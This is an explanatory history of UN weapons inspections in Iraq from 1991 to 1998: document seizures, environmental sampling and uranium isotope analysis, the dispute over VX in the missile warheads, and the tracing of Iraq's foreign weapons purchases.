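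The inspectors carried a chest of papers, some of them marked top secret, out of the basement and into the daylight. Gallucci doesn't read Arabic and is not a nuclear engineer, but he had seen enough information about weapon design to recognise the charts, pictures and scientific terms.

He expected Iraqi officials to take the papers back, so during the day he had some of the most incriminating ones taken off the site. He has never revealed how. That evening officials pushed the inspectors aside and seized everything they had. In the middle of the night they woke the team and returned the papers, but significant portions were missing. Gallucci thinks the scientist behind the nuclear programme came to the building that day. The transcript of his interview gives the name as "Jabar", presumably Jaffar Dhia Jaffar.

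Gallucci later said that the mission's most sensitive papers came from this first building, although the famous stand-off took place at the second. They may have survived because he had got them out, because the inspectors had already photographed them, or because the Iraqis returned them by mistake.

### The second building and the parking lot

The next day the team searched a building that the IAEA identifies as the headquarters of the weapons project, Petrochemical 3. Reporters described it as the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission's building. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Deploys Missiles as Iraq Again Detains U.N. Inspectors* (1991), the inspectors were trying to copy documents when officials ordered them out and demanded their film and videotape.

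Gallucci saw that the men approaching were the ones who had taken the papers the day before. He and Kay told everyone to put the documents inside their clothes, so that the officials would have to strip UN inspectors in a parking lot to get the papers. The officials chose not to, but said the team could not leave. By three the next morning, the 44 inspectors had spent more than 14 hours in six cars and a bus, surrounded by about 60 armed security men.

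Iraq's ambassador to the UN said that the papers were only personnel records. In a formal complaint, which the UN circulated as *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991), Iraq objected that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said that Kay wanted the documents for the CIA and denied that anyone was holding Kay. The claim about personnel files was probably partly true, since the seized papers included payrolls, which turned out to be useful evidence.

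The team had brought bottled water and American combat rations for a long stay. Gallucci slept on the roof of a four-wheel-drive vehicle, using a packet of macaroni and cheese as a pillow. The days were hotter than 100°F (38°C), and the medical officer worried about disease, so the inspectors lined up and showered under a spray of undrinkable water. Aziz later wanted to file a protest about their undressing. The inspectors also held lotteries for telephone calls home and played touch football, according to Stars and Stripes' *Iraq agrees to free U.N. observers* (1991).

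Every day the officials asked the inspectors whether they wanted to leave, and the inspectors replied that they wanted to leave with the documents. Kay gave interviews by satellite telephone, and television carried the scene around the world. By Friday the inspectors had done all they could on their own to prepare the documents, video and film.

### Pressure and release

The Security Council was already in dispute with Iraq over Iraq's refusal to let UNSCOM fly its own helicopters. Iraq gave way on Tuesday 24 September. The same day, the Council demanded that Iraq let the team leave at once, without conditions, and with every document the team thought appropriate. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that the Council also declared the commission the sole judge of which documents were subject to inspection, which legally settled the argument about personnel files. When an interviewer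 asked Gallucci years later what had entitled him to seize files from a government office, he cited resolution 687.

According to the chronology, a Council statement threatening enforcement by member states brought about the release. But the French ambassador who read out Tuesday's demand would not say what the UN would do if Iraq ignored it. The visible threat came from the United States, which announced that day that it was sending two battalions of Patriot anti-missile systems to Saudi Arabia, with roughly 100 missiles and 1,300 soldiers. Pentagon officials said this prepared the way for more forces, mainly warplanes, and an official of a coalition government told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans were considering air strikes. Britain was in less of a hurry, and its foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, recommended constant pressure because he took Iraq's resistance as a sign that the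 UN was "getting into the guts of their system".

Iraq found a way to back down by asking for a catalogue of all the papers, so that nobody could argue later about what the inspectors had taken. The Council accepted this on Thursday. On Friday the two sides agreed on how to copy the documents, which the team would keep.

Accounts differ on how long the stand-off lasted, mainly because people counted differently. Kay reported at three on Wednesday morning that it had begun around midday on Tuesday 24 September, and the IAEA dates its end to Saturday the 28th. That makes four nights, and UNSCOM calls it a four-day stand-off. Thorne writes of three days and nights, which fits if he stopped counting at Friday's agreement. Gallucci said eleven years later that it lasted four days and five nights, which works only if he included Monday night, when the Iraqis woke the team to return the first papers.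 UNSCOM also dates the start of the whole inspection to 21 September, a day earlier than the IAEA does, perhaps because it counted a day of travel.

### What the papers established

The most important find was a progress report on the weapons work. Thorne writes that it covered the key areas of developing a bomb and showed that theoretical studies and some practical work were under way. Ekéus called the archive the first documentary proof of what his commission had suspected. The organisation charts and payrolls showed a large, well-organised and well-funded programme. They also showed how many people the state was paying and whom they answered to, which the inspectors could not have learned from a floor plan.

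Experts had already estimated the programme's size without these papers. On 26 September, while the inspectors were still in the parking lot, government and private experts put the workforce at 10,000 or more, according to a press report reproduced by the Wisconsin Project as *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. They had drawn on satellites, defectors and inspections, and are unlikely to have had time to study the payrolls.

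The seventh inspection team arrived on 11 October to follow up the discoveries, and its weapons experts went back repeatedly to the sites they suspected. On 14 October, sixteen days after the release, Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on making a nuclear weapon. On 21 October, the team's last day, Iraq admitted that it had built Al-Atheer for this work as well as for producing materials. The United Nations published the team's report with a letter from Iraq, which the team considered important because it confirmed the September documents. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had done calculations and experiments on a basic weapon but did not yet have a working model.

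Iraq admitted little beyond what the papers had already proved. In November the eighth team pressed for answers to questions drawn from the captured progress reports. Its own report, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1991), describes the replies as vague and general. Iraq said, for example, that its research on separating the isotopes of lithium, a metal with some nuclear uses, was general science with no particular aim. The inspectors asked why it had classified the reports as secret. The Iraqis replied that the outside world would not have understood the work and would have criticised them severely. The classification gave the inspectors a question that Iraq found hard to answer, though it didn't prove that the research was meant for weapons.

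### How to take papers and keep them

A secret programme still has to pay people, assign them work and report to its funders, so it has to keep files. Iraq could strip the Tarmiya plant because it had stopped work, but it was harder for Iraq to do without the records of the whole project, and inspectors found many of them in the project's offices. The captured papers contained little about foreign purchases, and the eighth inspection team presumed that Iraq had destroyed most of the purchasing records.

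Inspectors need to block the stairways as well as film the exits, so that nobody can run off with documents. In USINFO (2002), a US government information service, a former inspector recalls a search for papers on Iraq's biological programme in which the team did this. A man ran down one of the stairways with documents under his arm, and when the inspectors stopped him, he said they were his wife's medical records. They were important papers on ricin, a poison that Iraq had tested for use in artillery shells.

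Inspectors also have to decide quickly what to take. Gallucci could identify a weapons paper from its diagrams, but a payroll looks like any other office list to someone who cannot read the headings. A team may have only a few hours, so it needs people who read Arabic and know the technical terms, and translators for much longer afterwards. The IAEA was still translating and evaluating the papers when it reported on 11 December, more than ten weeks after the release.

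Copying documents protects their contents if the other side takes the originals back. The Iraqis clearly understood this, since they demanded the film and videotape along with the paper. Photographing documents quickly and legibly takes skill, and Kay argued that a team should include someone who has practised it. Many people with this skill learned it in intelligence work, and he conceded that some teams had included technicians on loan from intelligence agencies. Sending the contents abroad protects them further, because local officials cannot confiscate information that has already reached headquarters. Kay wrote a report at the end of each day and faxed it to Vienna and New York.

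The inspectors kept custody of the second set by spreading it among dozens of people. The inventory that Iraq asked for helped both sides, because Iraq could not easily claim later that the inspectors had added a forgery, and the inspectors could show that nothing had gone missing. But Iraq now knew exactly what they had. In arguments over foreign purchases, Kay found that Iraqi officials would admit to the amount they thought he already knew about, and a full list of captured papers made it easier for them to judge that amount.

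### The calls to Washington

The satellite telephone also led to the mission's worst embarrassment. During the stand-off the inspectors used it to report their findings directly to the US State Department, and the UN later apologised officially, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*. Iraq exploited this in a letter that the UN circulated, citing Ekéus as telling journalists on 30 September that Kay had given Washington important information about the documents before it reached the UN.

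Iraq had every reason to put this in the worst light, but the apology leaves little doubt about the basic facts. Gallucci told The Hoya that the team had been in constant contact with the American government as well as UN headquarters. In his interview with the Yale-UN Oral History Project, Kay discusses a slightly different issue, his practice of sending daily reports to both Vienna and New York. He says this caused "great turmoil" on a later mission and that he ignored an order never to do it again. He does not mention the State Department there.

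The inspectors had good reasons to talk to Washington, which had supplied the tip and was moving missiles to the region, but they could have called New York first on the same telephone. Aziz had made his accusation about the CIA on the first day of the stand-off, and the calls made it harder to dismiss. They did not make it true, because a report on bomb design was exactly what the Council had sent the inspectors to find, whoever heard about it first.

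Blix told Kay that this mission, his third, was his last, and Kay left early in 1992 without leading another. He said one reason was the spying charge, which had compromised him so badly that he could not return to Baghdad.

### Why documents persuade, and how they mislead

At Tarmiya, Iraq could still offer an innocent explanation for what the inspectors photographed, because the photographs did not show what it was for. The people doing the work had written the progress report for their own side, not for inspectors. Iraq could not claim the work it described was innocent without explaining why its own staff had written something else. The inspectors could also show Iraq its own papers, although Washington had refused to let them show it the satellite pictures, and they could check the names in the papers against sites and people.

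A progress report is still a poor guide to how much a project has achieved, because its writers may exaggerate to please the people funding the work. The seventh team was right to return to the sites and question the Iraqis before judging how far the bomb design had got. An informer could also forge a document, just as one could invent a grave full of weapons. In this case, Iraq's letter removed the doubt about forgery.

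Selection is harder to guard against. Iraq had held the papers it returned on Monday night for hours, and the missing ones were presumably the most important. UNSCOM's final account, sent to the Security Council with the *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999), concludes that Iraq also withheld some categories of documents from the much larger collection it handed over from a farm in 1995. A gap in such a collection may mean that something never happened, or that somebody removed the file. The September haul contained almost no purchase records, but the inspectors could see the imported machines, so somebody had removed the records.

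### The document of July 1998

Iraq often told UNSCOM that the records inspectors wanted no longer existed or could not be found. Several times inspectors then found such records, or Iraq changed its story and produced them. At other times Iraq admitted that a document existed but called it irrelevant. UNSCOM replied, as the Security Council had in 1991, that relevance was for the commission to judge.

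In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi air force document listing the chemical weapons Iraq had used during its war with Iran in the 1980s. According to the document, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so more could have remained in 1991 than UNSCOM had calculated. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector. The Security Council demanded that Iraq return it, but Iraq did not.

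The chief inspector's legal position was as strong as Kay's had been in 1991, but Kay's team could hide the papers on dozens of people, and it had the Council's backing and an American force on the way. In 1998 the Iraqi officials only had to take one document from one person, and the Council's permanent members had split over sanctions. Within weeks Iraq suspended cooperation with disarmament inspections, though it allowed monitoring to continue until the end of October.

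UNSCOM still had the main figures, because the inspectors had seen them before they lost the document. But it could not go through the pages to find out why the totals differed. Iraq might have overstated its use of the bombs to hide a stock it still held. Or the air force's list might have been incomplete, since missing returns from a few units would also have lowered the total. UNSCOM was still asking for the document and an explanation of the discrepancy in January 1999.

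## Taking swipes, soil, water and metal for analysis

Although Iraqi officials could take a document back from an inspector, they could not remove every speck of uranium that their machines had shed. Moving solid material creates particles fine enough to get through the best ventilation filters, and even a thorough wash leaves some on the walls. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, describes Iraq as the first public demonstration of environmental sampling. In this method, inspectors collect dust, soil, plants or water, and laboratories search them for traces of undeclared work.

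Uranium suits this method unusually well. It occurs almost everywhere but nearly always contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, so any other share means somebody has processed it. Plutonium is an even clearer sign, because almost all of it is man-made. Inspectors looking for other things, such as AI chips, may have no marker this clear.

### From a cloth to a finding

The inspectors of 1991 improvised much of their procedure, and the IAEA later made it routine. An inspector wipes a surface with a square of cotton ten centimetres across. Equipment and horizontal surfaces are good places to swipe because dust settles on them. People, machines and draughts carry particles into corridors and neighbouring rooms, so the inspector does not have to reach the room where the secret work happened. Outdoors, inspectors can swipe window ledges, signs, shiny leaves and pine needles, which have a sticky coating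 that holds dust.

The cloths used for swipes must be free of particles from anywhere else. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), by David Donohue of the agency's laboratory, explains that staff pack the cloths in a clean room and check them for stray uranium and plutonium before use. Dixit (2016), in *Swipe check*, lists the contents of a kit: two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cloths and sealable bags. One inspector wipes while another holds the bag, and they keep the same roles all day to avoid carrying particles from one sample to the next. They take several swipes at each spot, record its exact location and double-bag the cloths. The IAEA then removes the names of the country and the site so that the outside analysts do not know where the samples came from.

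Laboratory staff first screen the cloth while it is still in its bag. Radioactive isotopes give off gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a detector can identify many of them through the plastic. In another quick test, staff direct X-rays at the cloth, which make any uranium on it give off X-rays of its own and show roughly how much there is. Staff use these results to choose slower measurements and to keep heavily contaminated cloths from dirtying the clean laboratory.

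In bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole cloth, add a measured amount of a tracer isotope, separate out the uranium and plutonium, and put them through a mass spectrometer. This instrument separates isotopes with a magnet, as a calutron does, but counts them rather than collecting them. Because the chemists know how much tracer they added, they can calculate the amounts of the other isotopes from their ratios to it.

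Bulk analysis measures a sample's average composition, which can hide a few unusual particles. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, 999 of them natural and one containing 90 per cent uranium-235. The average is about 0.8 per cent, which looks like very slight enrichment. Particle analysis would find the one weapons-grade particle. In one version, technicians fix the particles to clear plastic and put it in a reactor, where uranium and plutonium atoms split and leave tracks in the plastic. The technicians then look for the tracks under a microscope to locate the few particles of interest among thousands. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly ten billion atoms, enough for the best instruments to measure its isotopes. Laboratories often do both kinds of analysis, because particle analysis is expensive and bulk analysis covers more of the material.

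Analysts look at several isotopes together. Uranium-235 shows how enriched the uranium is. Uranium-234 helps identify the enrichment method, because calutrons and lasers separate it from uranium-235 and centrifuges do not. Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so its presence means some of the uranium has been through a reactor.

Finally, the IAEA compares the results with the declaration. If the two conflict, the laboratory repeats its measurement or analyses a stored duplicate, or inspectors take new samples. The agency also sends laboratories unmarked cloths whose contents it already knows, to catch those that find too much or too little. Even so, samples cannot reveal a finished plant that has never run, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected that they would rarely settle a case without other information.

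### What the samples of 1991 showed

The first eight nuclear inspections in Iraq produced 464 samples of non-nuclear material and 389 of nuclear material. Donohue and Zeisler, in *Dans les coulisses* (1992), describe how the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, handled them. The non-nuclear samples included graphite, steel and beryllium as well as environmental samples such as swipes, soil, plants and water. The sixth team, which spent four nights in a parking lot, brought back only seven samples. More than half of the 853 came from the third inspection, when Iraq admitted to enriching uranium, and the seventh, which followed up the seized documents.

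The biggest surprise was uranium that matched nothing Iraq had declared, including some with very little uranium-235 left in it. Every enrichment plant produces depleted uranium as waste. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and commercial plants left about 0.3 per cent in their waste because extracting more was not worth the cost. One sample from Iraq contained 0.06 per cent, too little for it to be ordinary commercial waste that Iraq might have bought abroad. It also did not look like the product of the centrifuges that inspectors had come to find.

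The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that only calutrons or lasers could have removed so much. Laser enrichment had not left the laboratory anywhere, and nobody believed that Iraq was ahead of Western developers. The calutron was the only remaining explanation, though experts took a while to accept it.

This argument has a gap, because an operator can also reach a very low figure by starting with uranium that is already depleted. The IAEA later met a mild case of this at an Australian research centre. The operators had fed depleted uranium into their centrifuges during early tests, so swipes there showed more depletion than they had declared.

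Colleagues of Donohue and Zeisler also received pieces of graphite from the large calutrons that had run at Tarmiya. They scraped about a gram of powder from the pieces with a razor blade, dissolved the uranium out of it with acid, and measured its isotopes.

| Calutron part | Uranium-235 in each piece (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Ion sources, where the uranium starts its path | 0.71, 0.71 |
| First collector | 0.76, 5.82, 4.76, 0.39, 6.84 |
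| Second collector | 0.06, 5.94, 4.22, 0.79 |

The ion sources contained only natural uranium, so Iraq had not fed the calutrons waste from elsewhere. The calutrons themselves had separated natural uranium into fractions containing between 0.06 and 6.84 per cent uranium-235.

As the table shows, the famous 0.06 per cent figure came from parts inside a calutron and was therefore not strictly environmental sampling. The laboratory received these parts only after Iraq had admitted to the calutrons in July, so they did not expose the programme. Earlier samples and the photographs of the trucks at Falluja had helped to force that admission. Neither account dates the laboratory results precisely enough to show how much the samples and the photographs each contributed.

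Sampling could also support Iraq's declarations. Iraq said it had drained five tanks at Tarmiya into plastic bottles and buried the bottles, which held several hundred grams of uranium enriched to between 3 and 6 per cent, as well as depleted and near-natural material. The laboratory measured enrichments of about 0.09, 0.18, 0.61, 3.2 and 5.8 per cent in the five batches, which agreed with the declaration. It could then calculate the total quantity of uranium from the concentration and the volume of the bottles.

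The laboratory could also check when Iraq's plutonium had been purified. Iraq admitted in July 1991 to having produced about 5 grams, far too little for a bomb. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium-241, which purification removes, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was last purified. The dates ranged from October 1988 to December 1990.

Testing metal samples sometimes dispelled suspicions. Inspectors had thought some pieces of steel were centrifuge parts, but analysis showed that they were not maraging steel, the alloy critical for centrifuge rotors.

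### Particles from somewhere else

A method that can detect a single particle can also pick up particles brought in from elsewhere. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a scientist from an American national laboratory apparently left specks of nuclear material from his workplace at several sites in Iraq, which inspectors unknowingly collected, producing false readings. Measuring the same cloths again would not have exposed the mistake, because the particles really were on them. The IAEA responded with stricter cleanliness and double bags.

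The 1986 Chernobyl accident had spread radioactive caesium as far as Iraq, and analysts had to allow for it, which they could not always do with confidence. In a later trial in Hungary, the IAEA found more caesium in river sediment downstream of a reactor than upstream, which suggested leaking fuel. But a leak should also have released cobalt-60, which forms in a reactor's steel, and the samples contained none. By 1995 the agency still could not say whether the caesium came from the reactor or from Chernobyl.

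Natural uranium also complicated the analysis. Soil contains about one part per million, but the concrete of one Iraqi building contained 25. Such concrete can mislead a screening test that measures only the amount of uranium, and in a bulk analysis its dust dilutes any enriched uranium on the same cloth. The uranium in the concrete has a normal share of uranium-235, so it can't make a sample look enriched.

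### Fifty stations on the rivers

Swipes are useful once inspectors have a building to wipe. To look for facilities that nobody suspected, the IAEA also sampled water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 river stations in Iraq every two years. Rain washes particles into rivers, and sediment can preserve a record of what came downstream. Inspectors can also follow a trace upstream towards its source, which is harder with airborne particles because the wind may have changed since it carried them.

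The Office of Technology Assessment thought the river samples would very likely reveal any significant plutonium production. They were a weaker test for enrichment, Iraq's main route to a bomb. In later trials, the IAEA found that enrichment plants left few detectable traces in water and that moss and lichen were better to sample. A small plant can also limit what it drains away, and a dry country may have too little rain to wash the rest into a river.

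The agency set up no air-monitoring stations in Iraq because they would have cost too much. Plumes drift unpredictably and may be short-lived, so inspectors would have had to build a dense network of stations and visit it constantly. They considered mounting air samplers on their vehicles, which already travelled all over the country.

### A negative result at Al Hakam

Inspectors first visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory, in September 1991. They took several samples from its equipment, and one outside laboratory found no biological warfare agents. Iraq had cleaned its production sites, removed records, altered equipment and prepared cover stories before any inspectors entered the country. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* warns that a negative result like this one can easily mislead inspectors and gives the inspected side something to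 exploit.

UNMOVIC thought a second laboratory and samples from the surrounding area would have improved the chances of finding something, although the methods of 1991 might still have missed it. At Al Dawrah, a vaccine plant where Iraq had also produced a biological agent, inspectors took no samples before 1995. A positive result from either site would have been strong evidence against Iraq, but because Iraq had had months to clean Al Hakam, the negative result there was only weak evidence in its favour.

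### VX: from research to 3.9 tonnes

Iraq left VX, a nerve agent more toxic than sarin, out of its first three declarations in 1991. In August of that year officials told inspectors that Iraq had researched it, and they admitted nothing further for more than three years. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 19 February 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) describes how the amount Iraq declared then grew under UNSCOM's questioning, from 260 kilograms in March 1995 to 1,250 kilograms that May and 3.9 tonnes in 1996. Iraq also acknowledged that it had decided to hide parts of the programme, and that in 1991 it had secretly destroyed the VX along with its key ingredients and records.

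Iraq now maintained that its VX production had failed. Officials said that the VX was impure and soon broke down, and that Iraq had therefore put it only into three bombs and a rocket warhead for storage tests.

UNSCOM took its first VX samples in April 1997, after Iraq had identified the production plant and where it had poured the agent on the ground. VX decays, so chemists looked for its breakdown products. An American laboratory found them on the equipment and in the soil, and Iraq accepted the results, which supported its account. But some of the soil also contained a stabiliser, which chemists add to slow the decay of an agent they want to store. Iraq had said that it used only two grams of stabiliser, for research, so this result weakened its claim that the programme had come to nothing.

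Chemists could not tell from the soil how much VX Iraq had made. Iraq said it had dumped 1.5 tonnes, but they would have found the same compounds if it had dumped half or twice as much. International experts who met Iraqi officials in February 1998 thought Iraq could have made 50 to 100 tonnes before 1991, of uncertain quality. They inferred this from Iraq's knowledge, equipment and experience with harder processes, so they were estimating capacity, not a stockpile. UNMOVIC later argued that it would have made no sense for Iraq to hide a failed programme in which it had no further interest. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, since Iraq may have wanted to protect its suppliers and officials.

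### The dispute over the warheads

In the spring of 1998 UNSCOM began examining the remains of 45 special Al-Hussein missile warheads, which Iraq had secretly blown up and buried in the desert. Iraq said that 25 had held biological agents and 20 had held a mixture of two alcohols used to make the nerve agents sarin and cyclosarin. It denied filling any of them with a finished chemical agent.

A US Army laboratory at Aberdeen, Maryland, found traces of VX in 11 of 46 samples from the fragments, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gulf Widens Between Iraq & UN as VX Tests Suggest Iraqi Duplicity* (1998). UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, gave the results to Iraq in June. He reported them to the Security Council on 24 June, according to a British minister in Hansard (1998), the record of the UK Parliament. Iraq accused Washington of fabricating the data, Inter Press Service (1998) reported.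 Butler had already authorised more tests in the United States, France and Switzerland. A second ministerial answer in Hansard (1998) records that French and Swiss experts were on the team that collected new samples in Iraq on 14 July.

UNSCOM's *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) reports the results. The French and Swiss laboratories analysed samples from the same 40 fragments.

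| Laboratory | Fragments | Traces of nerve agent | Traces of a decontaminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, first set | 46 | VX products in 11 samples | None |
| American, second set | 43 | None | In 5 samples |
| French | 40 | Product of an unidentified nerve agent in 1 sample | Yes |
| Swiss | 40 | None | Yes |

The press treated this as a disagreement between laboratories. Asked about it at the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998) on 17 September, a spokesman said the United States stood behind its finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Concludes Iraq Lied About Nerve Gas Arsenal* noted that only the American laboratory had found definitive evidence of VX. But that laboratory also found no VX in its second set of fragments, so the sharpest difference was between the first fragments and the later ones.

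Chance is a poor explanation for that difference. If 11 in every 46 fragments had carried VX traces, the probability of finding none in 43 others would have been less than 1 in 50,000. This is only a rough guide, because pieces of the same warhead share a history and the first set also included biological warheads, but something about the fragments or their handling had probably changed. The later samples contained the decontaminant and some unidentified compounds that were absent from the first set, and UNSCOM's experts found no obvious reason for this. Some newspapers speculated that Iraq had added the compounds to mask the VX. The American laboratory reviewed its work and ruled out contamination, though nobody outside the laboratory had repeated its positive result.

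Twenty-one experts from seven countries discussed these findings in New York on 22 and 23 October. The French experts said that the compound in their one positive sample could have come from a detergent, and that Iraq might have used the decontaminant to destroy biological agents. Others answered that the fragments came from the declared burial site for chemical warheads, and that Iraq had named different chemicals for cleaning biological warheads. The experts unanimously accepted the data from all three laboratories and concluded that the results contradicted Iraq's declarations.

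They could have reached that conclusion without the VX finding. All three laboratories had found traces of a decontaminant, which Iraq would hardly have needed for containers that had held only alcohol. The evidence for VX was weaker, because it came from one laboratory and one set of fragments. UNSCOM's final account, as circulated by Türk and van Walsum, is less careful and attributes the VX finding to its "laboratories", although only one had found it. UNMOVIC still listed VX as unresolved in March 2003.

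The same remains produced a clearer result about anthrax. Iraq had declared that it filled five warheads with anthrax spores and 16 with botulinum toxin, but UNSCOM found traces of the spores on pieces of at least seven. In July 1998 Iraq swapped the figures to 16 with anthrax and five with botulinum. It offered no documents to support the change, which contradicted three years of statements by the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads. One official explained that the new botulinum figure came from mathematical reasoning combined with the laboratory results. Sampling had proved the old declaration wrong, but Iraq could write a new one to fit the results once it knew them.

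After this experience, UNMOVIC changed its rules so that at least two outside laboratories would analyse every sample. Iraq would receive one portion and UNMOVIC would keep another for reference, so that either side could have the test repeated. UNMOVIC also concluded that inspectors should take samples routinely from the start. Inspectors had first checked the warhead fragments in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998.

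### How swipes became routine

Checking only declared material had failed in Iraq, so in 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to look for undeclared work. The programme centred on environmental sampling, which the agency tested in 11 countries. At an Australian research centre, swipes showed enriched uranium in a building 14 years after its centrifuges had been removed. At a South African enrichment plant, inspectors got comparable results from the process area, the side rooms and the outside of the buildings.

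The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw objections even from countries with nothing to hide. Samples might reveal a company's operating methods, and harmless traces might alarm people living near a plant. The IAEA nevertheless began environmental sampling in its ordinary inspections in 1996, under the safeguards agreements that states had already signed. Additional Protocols, which states sign separately, allow the agency to use the method more widely.

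The IAEA believed that routine sampling in the 1980s would easily have exposed Iraq's programme, since Iraq did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, which inspectors already visited. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that Iraq might have kept the work away from Tuwaitha if it had expected swipes there. Using separate sites would have made the programme more expensive and perhaps easier to detect in other ways, so sampling could have hindered Iraq even if the samples revealed nothing.

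Donohue told Reuters that the agency's clean laboratory at Seibersdorf grew out of the 1991 inspections. When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, they sent their swipe cloths there. Dawn reported that a week of screening some of the first ten samples had found no suspect uranium or plutonium.

Swipes have been a normal part of IAEA inspections since 1996. By 2016, according to Dixit, the Seibersdorf laboratory was analysing more than 300 samples a year with the help of 19 outside laboratories. Inspectors take most of them routinely at enrichment plants, research reactors and other declared sites, to check that nobody has handled undeclared nuclear material there.

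## Tracing what Iraq had bought abroad

Inspectors exposed Al Hakam in 1995 largely by tracing purchases, above all of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Neither samples nor intelligence tips had led them to the truth about the site. According to UNMOVIC, none of the sites that governments suggested had played any part in the biological programme.

### What a purchase leaves behind

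Inspectors first listed what a weapons programme would need. For biological weapons, the list included bacterial strains, growth medium, fermenters (the tanks in which bacteria multiply), dryers, mills to produce particles of the right size, and machines to fill containers. Inspectors then found out what foreign companies had sold to Iraq, and compared the sales with Iraq's declarations and with what they saw at the sites. If Iraq had bought something that it had not declared or could not show them, they asked what had happened to it.

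Tracing purchases works because the buyer does not hold all the records. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* describes the papers that a single order creates: a tender, an offer, a contract, insurance, customs forms and a certificate of delivery. There is usually also a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller once it has seen the shipping papers. Iraq could burn its own copies, but not those held by the manufacturer, the foreign bank or a freight company in a third country.

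Inspectors also read serial numbers, labels and the markings on crates, which often included a code for the final user. They visited bank branches in Iraq, where codes on accounts and letters of credit showed which organisation's budget the money came from, but inspectors could interpret these codes only if they already knew how the weapons programmes were organised. They questioned everyone involved in the purchases, from senior managers to truck drivers.

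Missiles were the simplest case because each had a serial number. Iraq had imported 819 Scuds, and a foreign supplier gave inspectors quantities and serial numbers to check against Iraq's account. UNSCOM also received many reports that Iraq had bought Scuds from other countries. In April 1995 it told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of such purchases and had concluded that there were none (United Nations, *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*, 1995). For the chemical programme, suppliers' records led inspectors to dozens of pieces of processing equipment that Iraq had not declared.

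### How Iraq did its buying

UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers that provided major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. The count, which excludes the nuclear programme, covers government agencies, private companies and individual brokers. About 80 foreign bank branches handled the payments, and dozens of freight companies moved the goods. Some suppliers knew what Iraq wanted the goods for, but many did not.

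At first Iraq hardly needed to hide these purchases. In the 1970s and early 1980s no international controls covered the sale of chemical or biological equipment with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" goods), so Iraqi weapons establishments could order directly from manufacturers. In 1984, after a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war, several governments began to require export licences for the ingredients. They started to coordinate their rules in 1985 through the Australia Group, an informal body, and in 1987 seven states agreed on similar controls for missile technology.

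Export controls left Iraq's chemical programme short of ingredients and kept its biological programme from buying large fermenters. Iraq responded by ordering from countries that had few controls or did not enforce them. It also tried to buy whole companies to get their technology, and ordered more of some goods than it needed in case supplies stopped.

Iraq also built longer chains of middlemen. A broker with an office in a third country would order through a foreign trading company, which bought from the manufacturer. The end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods, named the trading company or an Iraqi front organisation. Freight companies then took the goods to one of Iraq's neighbours, where an Iraqi shipper collected them. Each extra link added to the cost, but Iraq still bought more than a thousand tonnes of chemical weapons ingredients this way. In one case,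 it used a false certificate to get several hundred tonnes of a key ingredient from a single supplier.

Inside Iraq, the weapons programmes placed orders in other agencies' names. The state organisation for oil refineries handled contracts for the chemical programme, and the ministries of agriculture, oil and health bought laboratory equipment for the biological one. The biological programme belonged to the Technical Research Centre, which bought mostly through the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, or TSMID. TSMID was officially an office of the Ministry of Trade, but an Iraqi order of January 1986, cited in UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme*, states that it "will be the civilian cover" for the research centre. TSMID's staff belonged to the centre and reported to its head of finance.

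Much less information is available about nuclear purchases. In his interview with the Yale-UN Oral History Project, Kay recalls asking why inspectors had found so little Soviet equipment. Iraqi officials told him that they paid top prices and wanted the best, so they tried the West first, then Asia, and the Soviet Union only when nobody else would sell. Most of the senior scientists had trained in the West and ordered the same instruments they had used as students. Iraq also used Western designs, working from American plans for its calutrons and a design from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, for its centrifuges. This suggests that knowing where a programme's scientists studied could help investigators decide where to look for suppliers.

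### Why companies talked

Suppliers had little to gain from helping the inspectors. A company that had sold Iraq a fermenter or a machine tool risked bad publicity, and perhaps prosecution if it had broken export law. UNSCOM had wide powers inside Iraq, but it could not search an office in Germany or Britain. Kay said in every case he knew of, a national government had directed the inspectors to the company. When inspectors approached companies on their own, the companies essentially refused to cooperate.

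UNMOVIC's account is a little more hopeful. It reports that inspectors set up contacts with former suppliers both through governments and independently. Kay left early in 1992, whereas UNMOVIC is describing the whole period of inspections, so some companies may have become more willing after he left. Governments varied in how much they helped, and inspectors never cleared up several important purchases. In April 1995 UNSCOM was still waiting for a number of countries to answer questions about missile parts.

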